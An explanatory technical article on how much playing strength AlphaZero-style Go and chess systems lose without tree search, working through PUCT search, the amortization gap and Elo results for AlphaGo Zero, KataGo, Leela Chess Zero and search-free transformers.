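# How much strength AlphaZero-style game systems keep without tree search, and what their networks do not know

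## Policy network, value network and tree search: what the gap measures

AlphaZero-style systems learn a game by playing against themselves and choose each move with a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and returns, in a single evaluation, a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses those numbers to explore possible continuations, one position at a time, and then selects a move. DeepMind introduced the design in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play. It then extended the design to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, and to Atari video games with MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game instead of the written rules. The open-source programs KataGo (for Go) and Leela Chess Zero (for chess) use the same design.

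An AlphaZero-style system plays worse when the search is switched off and the network chooses moves alone. The size of the drop indicates how much of the system's skill comes from a single evaluation of the network and how much the search has to work out at every move. This matters to anyone trying to understand the system by studying its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because some of what the system can do may not be in them in any readable form.

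### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It has one network with a shared body and two outputs, called heads. The policy head (also called the policy network) gives 362 probabilities, one for each of the board's 361 points and one for passing. The value head (or value network) gives a single number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

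Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of future positions in repeated passes, which programmers call visits, playouts or simulations. Each visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position s along the way it takes the move a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found on earlier visits to the move. P(s, a), the "prior", is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The rule is called PUCT, for predictor-guided upper confidence bound. Its second term is large for a move that has a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the number of visits to the move grows.

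When a visit reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves from there. The search then passes the value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and setting the move's Q to the average of all the values passed back through it. The sign flips at every step, because −0.42 for the opponent is +0.42 for the player who moved there.

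After a fixed number of visits (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training games) the program plays a move. In serious play it takes the most visited one. In the first 30 moves of a training game it draws a move at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games differ. For each position it stores three things: the position s, the share of visits π(a) that each move received, and, once the game is over, the result z. The training step then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

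loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted value v towards the actual result. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the visit shares π and the predicted probabilities p, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The last term keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. KataGo and some later systems predict a probability for each possible result instead of a single value, but their policy targets still start from the visit shares.

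The updated network then guides the search in the next games, the search returns better moves, and the next update has better targets. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 40 days and 29 million games to make their strongest version. Each stored example keeps the visit shares and the final result, but not the tree of replies and counter-replies that made one move look better than another.

### A worked example

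Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy network gives priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose that every visit behind A returns a value of 0.10 for the player to move, every visit behind B returns −0.17, and every visit behind C returns 0.42. (In a real search these values drift as the tree deepens.) In a game without draws, 0.42 means winning about 71% of the time and 0.10 means winning 55%. Set c to 1.1, as Wu (2020) did for KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, and give untried moves a Q of zero, as AlphaGo Zero does. Working through the formula gives these visit counts:

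| Move | Prior | Value | Visits after 9 | Visits after 19 | Visits after 400 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 8 | about 40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.17 | 1 | 2 | about 10 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0 | 9 | about 350 | 0.875 |

Eight of the first nine visits go to A because its prior is so high. Each of them lowers A's exploration term, while the term for C, still unvisited, grows with the total number of visits. At the tenth visit, C's score (0.33) is higher than those of B (0.325) and A (0.32), so C is chosen. That visit returns a value of 0.42, and from then on C gets visits because of its value. By the nineteenth visit, C has the most visits.

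Frankston and Howard (2026) explain in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* that the moves' scores approach one another as visits accumulate, and that the search never entirely stops visiting an inferior move. At 400 visits, all three scores in the example are 0.42 or 0.43. The visit counts can also be used to infer the search's value estimates. With these priors, a split of 40, 10 and 350 visits implies that the estimate for C was about 0.32 above A's and about 0.59 above B's.

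How far did the search move away from the network's proposal? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the visit shares from the priors:

0.10 ln(0.10/0.60) + 0.025 ln(0.025/0.30) + 0.875 ln(0.875/0.10) ≈ −0.18 − 0.06 + 1.90 ≈ 1.66 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The result would be zero if the search had reproduced the priors. Nearly all of the result here comes from C.

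The policy head turns raw scores into probabilities. The slope of the training loss with respect to each score is the prior minus the visit share, which is +0.50 for A, +0.275 for B and −0.775 for C. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the scores for A and B and raises the score for C. If a single step with a step size of 0.1 changed only these three scores, C's probability would rise only from 0.10 to about 0.11. In practice, the step changes weights that the network also uses for every other position, so the network learns to give C a high probability only if that change is compatible with the training targets for thousands of other positions.

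### Amortization and its gap

Amortization means training a network to give in one step an answer that one would otherwise compute afresh for each case. Training takes a lot of computation, but each case afterwards takes little. The term "amortization gap" comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics in which a model assumes that hidden causes lie behind each observation x. For an image of a handwritten digit, these might be the slant and thickness of the strokes. Finding the exact distribution of the causes usually takes too much computation, so one fits a simpler distribution q and scores the fit with a quantity L[q], which can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability of the observation. One can either search for the best simple distribution, q*, separately for each image or train a network to produce a q for any image in one pass.

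Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total shortfall into two parts:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even with the best simple distribution. The second is the amortization gap, which comes from using the network's quick answer instead of optimizing for each case. The amortization gap was larger on harder data. It made up 1.34 of 2.77 nats on handwritten digits in the standard setup, and 37.47 of 52.22 on a simplified set of colour photographs.

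In games, the position takes the place of the image, the search replaces case-by-case optimization, and the raw policy (play that takes the policy network's most probable move after one evaluation) replaces the quick answer. The amortization gap is then the difference in quality between the search's choice and the raw policy's. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the visit shares track the move probabilities that maximize average Q minus a penalty for straying from the prior. The weight of the penalty falls as visits accumulate, in the example from about 0.28 after 9 visits to about 0.055 after 400. So the search starts from the network's guess and refines it for one position. Statisticians do the same when they use a network to propose a starting point and then improve it step by step, which *A Tutorial on Deep Latent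 Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) mentions as a way to reduce the amortization gap.

The analogy is looser in other respects. In the statistical case the gap cannot be negative, because q* is by definition the best member of its family, but search can choose a worse move than the raw policy in a given position. The search result also depends on the number of visits, so a gap in a game means little unless that number is given. Search also uses information that a single evaluation lacks, because it plays moves out under the rules and sometimes reaches a finished game with a known score.

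Most important, the search relies on the same network that it is supposed to improve on. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) note in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that search improves the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. If the only change to the example were that the value network rated every position after C at −0.40, although C is still the best move, the same formula would give C about four visits in 400, and training would lower its prior from 0.10 towards 0.01. Search and raw policy would then both wrongly choose A, and the amortization gap in this position would be zero. The error would fall under the counterpart of what Cremer and colleagues call the approximation gap, which here is the distance between the search and perfect play.

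### Measuring strength in Elo

For whole games, researchers express the gap in Elo, a rating scale that turns differences in rating into expected results. If players a and b have ratings R(a) and R(b), the expected score of a, counting a draw as half a point, is

E(a) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(b) − R(a)) / 400))

A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points means about 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. (The AlphaGo Zero paper writes the formula with the natural exponential, but the 75% chance of winning it gives for a 200-point lead fits base 10.) On this scale, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated 3,055 and the full system 5,185.

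Gaps of that size are too wide to measure in a direct match. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network on a single eight-GPU machine and rated it at 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Taken literally, the difference of 1,593 points means that the raw policy would score about one point in 9,600 games against the searching version. Braun therefore matched each version against the chess engine Stockfish at settings of roughly equal strength and combined the results on one scale. That scale is approximate, since the same raw policy rated 1,717 against a stronger Stockfish setting.

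Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a chess network without search that is rated 2,895 against humans in online blitz but 2,299 in a tournament of engines. An Elo gap between two versions of a system is therefore informative when both played in the same pool, and gaps from different pools are hard to compare.

### Three settings that pass for "no search"

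The phrase "without search" covers at least three different ways of playing. The raw policy evaluates the current position once and plays the most probable move. A one-move value lookup uses the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. In chess that takes about 30 evaluations instead of one, and one could fairly call it a search of depth one. Finally, some experiments keep the tree search but limit it to very few visits. As Wu notes, this is the same as the raw policy when there is a single visit, since that visit goes to the move with the highest prior, but it is not the same with ten or a hundred visits.

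In the worked example, the same weights produce different moves depending on how they are used. The raw policy plays A. The value lookup immediately plays C, because the value network rates the position after C correctly when it evaluates it. A search of ten visits still plays A, but a search of nineteen plays C. Whether "the network" has the right answer therefore depends on which head is used and which position it evaluates.

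The difference is large in real systems too. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated AlphaZero's chess play at 1,777 with the policy network alone, 1,992 with the value lookup, and 2,470 with 400 visits. Removing search therefore lowers the rating by 693 points if the policy network plays alone, or by 478 if the value lookup is used. The size of the search also matters. In Braun's matches, the first 100 visits brought the rating to 2,456 and accounted for half of the gain from 100,000 visits. The amortization gap proper is between the search and the raw policy, because the policy head learns from the search's choices, whereas the value head learns from the results of the games.

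### Why a gap remains

One possible cause is too little computation in a single pass. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has about 80 layers and applies the same layers to every position, whether it is quiet or depends on a capture thirty moves deep. The search can use 1,600 evaluations on the second kind. Evidence from statistics supports this explanation. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the network that produces the quick answer, the amortization gap on images of clothing fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, though most of the gap remained. In Go, human beginners learn early to read ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the entire board, while AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. This may be because reading ladders takes many sequential steps, but a shortage of good examples could also explain it.

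Having too few training examples of some positions is itself a cause of the gap. Trudeau and Bowling observe that AlphaZero starts its training games from the opening position and picks moves at random only near the start, so it sees few positions that are deep in the game or off the usual paths. The network has to extrapolate in those positions, while the search can at least examine the position being played. Trudeau and Bowling instead start many training games from an archive of earlier positions, which made learning more efficient in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. A bigger network does not fix this problem and may make it worse. In the statistical setting, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network with too little capacity widens the gap on the training data, but one with too much generalizes worse to new data.

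The training target may also be wrong for play without search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit shares are only a noisy proxy for the move that wins most often when no search will follow. For example, a sacrifice may win if the next six moves are exact and lose otherwise. It is correct for a player who will search at each of those moves, but a raw policy that is likely to miss one of them may do better with a safer move. A network that imitates the search perfectly would still play the sacrifice. The training positions also differ from those the raw policy meets in play, because the training games come from the strong player with search, and the weaker raw policy soon reaches positions that such a player would have avoided.

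Visit shares are flawed even as a record of what the search found. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the current position to encourage exploration, so the training target includes visits that bad moves received only because of the noise. KataGo therefore subtracts most of these visits before training. Grill and colleagues add that a good move found late may not collect enough visits to reflect its value, and that a move with no visits gets no improvement. In the example, a search that stopped after nine visits would have given C, the best move, a share of zero, and training would have lowered its probability.

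A larger network should narrow the gap if the cause is a lack of computation, more varied starting positions if it is a lack of examples, and direct training on games without search if it is the wrong target. If one of these changes narrows the gap, that is some evidence for the matching cause, although several causes probably act together in a real system.

A gap in Elo is an average over whole games, and it does not say what is missing in any particular position. For that, three terms are useful:

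- *Unexpressed knowledge* is a right answer that the network computes internally but does not give as its output.
- *Search-only knowledge* is a right answer that the network does not compute when it evaluates the position, but that search with the same network finds.
- A *shared blind spot* is an error of the network that survives in search because the search relies on the same network, as happens in the cyclic attack on Go programs, where the victim misjudges a ring-shaped group of stones.

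## Go: AlphaGo Zero and KataGo with and without search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. AlphaGo Zero's tournament ratings show the gap in playing strength between the raw policy and the full program with search, but only at one large amount of search. Anyone can download KataGo and run it with any number of visits, so people can measure how the gap grows as visits are added.

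### AlphaGo Zero's two ratings

AlphaGo Zero's ratings of 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it come from a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran among their own programs and a few older ones. The raw policy, which plays without search, entered as a separate player using the same network. Each program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. In its training games, 1,600 search visits took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds at that speed would allow roughly 20,000.

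| Player | Elo | Record against humans |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | none |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw policy | 3,055 | none |

The raw policy, which used one network evaluation per move, finished only 89 Elo points behind AlphaGo Fan, an expected score of about 0.37 against it. AlphaGo Fan was two years older and had a weaker network, but it searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors.

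The raw policy is rated 2,130 Elo points below the version that uses search. That gap gives odds of 10^(2130/400), or about 211,000 to 1, so the raw policy should win roughly one game in 200,000 against the searching version.

Silver and colleagues estimated the 2,130-point gap with a program that fits ratings to all the tournament results together, and nobody has played 200,000 games to check it directly. The gap is in effect the sum of four smaller ones: 89 points from the raw policy to AlphaGo Fan, 595 from there to AlphaGo Lee, 1,119 to AlphaGo Master and 327 to AlphaGo Zero. Adding them assumes that each is accurate and that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B by some margin and B beats C by another, A would beat C by the sum of the two.

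A separate match supports the rating gap at the top, between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 with two hours per player, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The larger gaps are much harder to measure because one-sided results show little about the size of a lead. For example, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game would win all 100 about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with any lead above roughly 600 points.

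Bias is also a concern, because ratings computed only from games among related programs come out unrealistically high. Silver and colleagues therefore included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation. It is safest to conclude that the raw policy plays at about the level of AlphaGo Fan and that the full system would beat it practically every time, though we cannot tell from the data whether the full system would lose one game in 20,000 or one in 200,000.

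### The policy network of 2016

Go networks could play respectably without search before AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves from 30 million positions. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself and adjusting its weights to favour the moves it made in games it won. Without search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and was ranked 2 dan, a solid amateur level, on the online server KGS. The best earlier network, trained only on human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

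The network trained on human games was much weaker on its own, with a rating of 1,517, than AlphaGo on a single machine, which rated 2,890. This difference is not strictly an amortization gap, because neither training stage used the search's choices as a target.

In these experiments, the network improved by reinforcement learning beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games when neither used search, but AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network guided its search. Silver and colleagues suspected that human moves give the search a varied set of candidates, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

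A network's speed also affects how well it plays with search. Averaging a network's output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its win rate without search against a reference network from 67% to 69%. But when AlphaGo searched with the averaged network, its win rate fell from 55% to 5%, because each evaluation took nearly eight times as long.

### KataGo from one visit to 512

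*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo. The paper also estimates the strength of the best KataGo network of the time, which it calls Latest, on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates professional players. The top human there was rated 3,845.

| Visits per move | Gain over no search | Estimated rating | Compared with humans |
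|---|---|---|---|
| no search | – | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 325 | 3,063 | in the world's top 500 |
| 128 | about 1,280 | about 4,020 | above the best player |
| 512 | 1,762 | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best player |

The numbers for 128 visits are a straight-line interpolation on a logarithmic scale between the rows for 8 and 512. They are consistent with the paper's statement that Latest is superhuman beyond 128 visits. The same interpolation puts Latest level with the best human at around 80 visits, far fewer than the 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training games.

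Latest gains about 108 points per doubling of visits from 1 to 8, and about 240 per doubling from 8 to 512. A likely reason for the smaller early gains is that an eight-visit search often just confirms the raw policy's choice, as it did in the worked example with moves A, B and C.

The gains are more reliable than the ratings, because the ratings depend on where the whole curve sits on the human scale. Wang and colleagues placed it there in five steps:

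1. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals using 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assume that it would win at least 90% of games against the world's best player, and so rate it at 4,245 or more.
2. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395.
3. An older KataGo network, which they call Original, was slightly stronger than that version with equal visits, so it also gets 4,395 at 80,000 visits.
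4. Cutting Original from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, by extrapolation.
5. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against Original with 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points lower still, at 2,738.

The last step is the best evidence in the chain because it is a direct match with enough games to measure a lopsided result. A newer and much better trained network playing without search lost more than 99% of its games to an older network that searched with 1,600 visits.

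The other steps could shift the result by a hundred points or more in either direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 straight wins only support a win rate above about 83%, which would mean a lead of about 280 points instead of 400. On the other hand, the third step assumes KataGo is no stronger than ELF OpenGo, while Wu measured leads of 81 and 96 points in two matches of 400 games. As a sanity check, Wang and colleagues cite the rating of AlphaGo Zero's raw policy, 3,055. That is 317 points above their estimate of 2,738 for KataGo, although they expect recent KataGo networks to be the stronger ones if anything. The two ratings are on different scales, so the gap doesn't refute the estimate, but it does suggest that the estimate may be too low.

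### How good is KataGo without search?

Wang and colleagues describe the same no-search player as "competitive with top professionals" in their background section, comparable to a top-100 European player in the evaluation section, and "at the level of a weak professional" in the appendix. Both of the stronger-sounding passages cite that appendix.

The European comparison comes from KGS, where three accounts running a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. The nearby human players whom Wang and colleagues could identify ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe. This evidence is rough because people play less carefully online than in tournaments, and some cheat by consulting a program. Players can also face the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses, which would lower its rank.

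The "weak professional" description comes from the 2,738 estimate and is consistent with the European comparison, because a weak professional by world standards is a strong player in Europe. The highest-rated European professional stood at 2,979 on goratings.org, far below the leading players in East Asia. A player rated 2,738 would score about 20% against that European and win fewer than one game in 500 against the world's number one. "Competitive with top professionals" overstates what the appendix supports.

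*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more recent measurement, on a 9×9 board. The weakest of its several KataGo opponents used one visit per move, which means it played from its raw policy without search. A tree search that used an evolved heuristic instead of a neural network won 1.2% of games against it with 100 simulations per move, and 9.6% with 1,600. A search guided by a newly trained neural network won at most 0.2%. KataGo's raw policy therefore beat both programs in at least nine games out of ten, even though reading ahead is much easier on a board this small. These results can't be converted to a human rating because neither search program has one.

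### Why better training does not close the gap

The policy network learns to imitate the search, so one might expect the gap to shrink as training goes on. In KataGo it hardly does. Wang and colleagues plotted the ratings of several KataGo networks of different strength against the number of visits. On a logarithmic scale each network gives a roughly straight line, and the lines have similar shapes, with those of stronger networks simply shifted upwards. If n is the number of visits and R(n) the rating, each line is approximately

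R(n) ≈ R(1) + b · log₂ n

Here R(1) is the rating of the raw policy and b is the rating gain per doubling of visits. The gap between the raw policy and a search with n visits is b · log₂ n. Training raises R(1) but leaves b about the same, so search improves too and the raw policy stays about as far behind.

"Straight" is only approximate, and the slope differs between systems and between ranges of visits:

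| Player | Range of visits | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, Latest | 1 to 8 | about 108 |
| KataGo, Latest | 8 to 512 | about 240 |
| KataGo, Original | 1,600 to 80,000 (extrapolated) | about 148 |
| Heuristic search on 9×9 against one-visit KataGo | 100 to 1,600 | about 94 |
| Braun's chess network | 400 to 1,600 | about 81 |

The chess figure is a trend that Braun fitted to noisy match results, and the other figures follow from the ratings and win rates above. The parallel lines are based on KataGo ratings from games among KataGo networks only, so the bias that Silver and colleagues warned about may have exaggerated the rating differences. It would probably have done so for weak and strong networks alike, which would leave the lines parallel.

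### Trading training for search

Training does not close the gap within a given network, but it can replace search when the aim is to reach a fixed level of play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training is needed to replace a given amount of search in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. An existing program can play Hex perfectly on these boards, which gave the ratings a fixed upper limit.

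Training with ten times more computation raised the rating by about 500 points in the range where networks were still improving. Jones also varied the search on the 9×9 board between 1 and 512 positions per move. With each tenfold increase in training computation, a player could keep the same strength with about 15 times less computation during play. This held down to a search of a single position, which is the raw policy. At that rate, a raw policy would need about 34 times the training computation to match a player that searches 64 positions, and about 200 times to match one that searches 512.

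Jones had expected a given amount of computation to add much less strength during play than during training. He suggests the two effects are so close because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that may arise.

KataGo allows a rough comparison with Jones's rule. Wang and colleagues give 513 GPU-days of training for the original KataGo and at least 15,881 for Latest, about 31 times as much. Jones's rule would predict a saving in search of about 57 times. By interpolation, Latest needs about 34 visits to match Original with 1,600, or 47 times fewer. The agreement is partly luck, because Jones measures computation rather than visits, and each evaluation of Latest takes nearly five times as much computation as one of Original. The saving in computation is only about tenfold.

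Hex and Go networks also seem to differ in how close they are to perfect play. In Hex, a snapshot's rating follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows, and it cannot rise above the rating of perfect play. Once the raw policy plays perfectly, search cannot improve it, so the gap is zero. On a 9×9 board, a Hex network can learn to play perfectly in about three hours on one graphics processor, at least when it uses search. The KataGo curves show no sign that Go networks are close to such a ceiling.

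With a larger network, AlphaGo Zero might have had a stronger raw policy for the same amount of training. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) derived the best network size for a given training budget from experiments in Connect Four and Pentago, two much simpler games. If the same law held in Go, AlphaGo Zero should have used a network up to a hundred times larger. According to the paper, the law may not carry over, and a larger network takes longer to evaluate, which is a drawback for a player with five seconds per move.

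Search also takes computation during training, so more search per move means fewer games on the same budget. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with different numbers of visits per move and tested each version against a fixed opponent. With two visits per move, the win rate stopped improving at about 18% however long training lasted. With 16 it reached 89% at the largest budgets, and with 64 it was at 72% and still rising. A search of two visits can hardly depart from the network's first choice, so it gives the network little to learn from. With 64, each game takes so much computation that the network trains on too few games.

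### Does Elo exaggerate the gap?

A raw policy could choose well in most positions and still lose nearly every game, because one serious mistake can decide a game of Go. Suppose that each player makes 75 moves, that the raw policy makes a losing mistake on 6% of its moves, and that its opponent makes none and punishes every one. The raw policy would then win about 1% of games, which is close to its actual result against Original and corresponds to a gap of about 800 points. If games were twice as long, the same 6% would produce a gap of about 1,600 points. With 75 moves each, AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points would require losing mistakes on only about 15% of moves.

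The model is crude, since real mistakes vary in size and opponents make them too. It still supports the objection in one respect, because it shows that a large Elo gap does not imply that the network is wrong in most positions. Jones's results also support it. In Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grows by hundreds of Elo points with each increase in board size, so part of any Elo gap reflects the length and complexity of the game. A gap of 2,130 points in Go therefore can't be compared directly with one of 693 points in chess.

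Elo also fails because it treats strength as a single number. This matters particularly for players without search, which never read ahead and may have weaknesses that some opponents exploit more than others. In the 2016 AlphaGo tournament, the human-trained policy network won 78% of its games against a version of AlphaGo that searched without any neural network, and that version won 78% of its games against Pachi. These results suggest that the policy network should beat Pachi easily, but it won only 55% of their games, compared with the roughly 78% predicted from its rating.

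Comparing the raw policy with the search position by position avoids these problems. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) did this with four KataGo networks on four complete games, using a search of 100,000 visits. It measured how often the search chose the raw policy's top move. Agreement ranged from 53% to 64% in individual games. Over all 956 positions, it was 57.5% for the weakest network and 61.5% for the strongest. So the raw policy and the search often disagree, even after much more training.

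Many of these disagreements are probably harmless. A Go position often has several moves of nearly equal value, and even two searches of different lengths can choose different moves. In Braun's chess experiments, a search of 600 visits chose the same move as one of 10,000 visits in only 72% of positions. In the simple model above, about one disagreement in six would have to be a losing mistake to produce the result against Original.

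Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also measured the size of the disagreement, using one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's move probabilities p and the search's visit shares π, in the direction

D(p ‖ π) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / π(a) )

This divergence is measured in the opposite direction from the one in the worked example, where it would be 1.60 nats instead of 1.66. It is large when the search abandons a move that the network considered very probable. Of the two networks compared, the stronger had a smaller average divergence but a larger maximum.

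One explanation for the extreme values is that stronger networks tend to be more confident, so their errors produce larger values. If a network gives a move a probability of 0.60 and the search gives it 1% of the visits, that move contributes about 2.5 nats. At a probability of 0.99, it contributes about 4.5. The maximum also depends on very few of the 915 positions, so a different sample might give a less extreme maximum.

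If the pattern is real, it helps explain how the average disagreement can shrink while the Elo gap stays the same. Training removes many ordinary disagreements but leaves a few positions in which the network is confidently wrong and the search corrects it. A stronger opponent is more likely to win because of such a mistake. Rare errors would then account for a good part of the gap, which is the objection's claim, and they would be hard to find by testing the raw policy on typical positions. Shared blind spots, where the search repeats the network's mistake, do not show up in the divergence.

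## Chess: AlphaZero, Leela and networks built to play without search

In Go, the gap in strength between KataGo's raw policy and its search stays about the same however much the network is trained. Chess allows a finer comparison, because Ruoss and colleagues entered the raw policy, the one-move value lookup and the full search of both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) in the same tournament. They also entered networks they trained specifically to play without search. Later work on Leela measures how strong its raw policy has become since then and identifies the positions where it still fails.

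### Eleven players in one tournament

Ruoss and colleagues took ten million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, evaluated every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of a move's chance of winning. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict this estimate from the position and the move. To play, the transformer evaluates each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning. AlphaZero's policy head also imitates a search, but it learns how often the search visited each move rather than the move's estimated chance of winning.

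Each pair of players played 400 games from standard openings. The ratings below have margins of error of 15 to 25 points. The puzzle column gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each player solved. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, raw policy | 1,777 | 56.1% | 5 ms |
| AlphaZero, value lookup | 1,992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
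| AlphaZero, 400 visits | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, raw policy | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, value lookup | 2,418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, 400 visits | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% | 15 ms |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% | 32 ms |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
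| Stockfish, 1.5 s for the whole position | 2,935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |

Leela's raw policy is 566 points weaker than Leela with search, while the gap for AlphaZero is 693 points. Two programs are too few to establish that the gap narrows as networks improve. Leela's network is much stronger than AlphaZero's, but the two also differ in architecture and training data.

The two Stockfish rows show how much a search gains from choosing which moves to spend time on. Both versions use about a second and a half per position, but the one that must spend the same time on every legal move is 224 points weaker. The transformers were trained on this weaker version's evaluations, and the largest is still 412 points behind it, so training on a search's evaluations leaves a gap too. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size again added 40. At 40 to 60 points per doubling,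 closing the gap would take seven to ten more doublings, or a network at least a hundred times larger. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that size alone would be enough.

The players rank differently on puzzles than in games. Leela's raw policy and the largest transformer have almost the same rating, but the raw policy solves 88.6% of the puzzles and the transformer 95.4%. AlphaZero with search solves 95.6%, slightly more than the transformer, but is rated 171 points higher. Puzzles test sharp positions in which usually only one move works, while much of a game consists of quieter decisions, and Leela's raw policy must compensate there for its weaker play in sharp positions. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that did not play in the tournament, solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's raw policy.

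AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish received the earlier moves of the game, but the transformers received only the current position. They therefore could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, and Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for this.

### Why the value lookup beats the raw policy

With the same weights, the value lookup beats the raw policy by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. One possible reason is that it uses about 30 evaluations instead of one. Another is that it evaluates the board after the move, so the network doesn't have to work out the resulting position itself. A third is that the value head learned from a better training signal.

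An experiment with three small transformers helps to separate these reasons. Ruoss and colleagues trained one to predict Stockfish's best move, one to predict the value of a position, and one to predict the value of a move in a position, using the same number of examples for each. The position-value network, which plays by value lookup, finished 264 points ahead of the best-move network, which plays like a raw policy. The move-value network finished 252 points ahead of the best-move network, although it never receives the board after the move. Giving the network that board therefore seems to add little, at least at this size.

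The remaining explanations are the number of evaluations and the training signal. Ruoss and colleagues favour the training signal, because a network that learns only the best move doesn't learn how much better it was than the next. They suspect that training on the full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. AlphaZero and Leela partly test this, since their policy heads already learn from each move's share of the search visits. Their value heads still play better than their policy heads, even though they learn from a noisier signal, the final result of the game. The extra evaluations therefore probably account for a good part of the difference.

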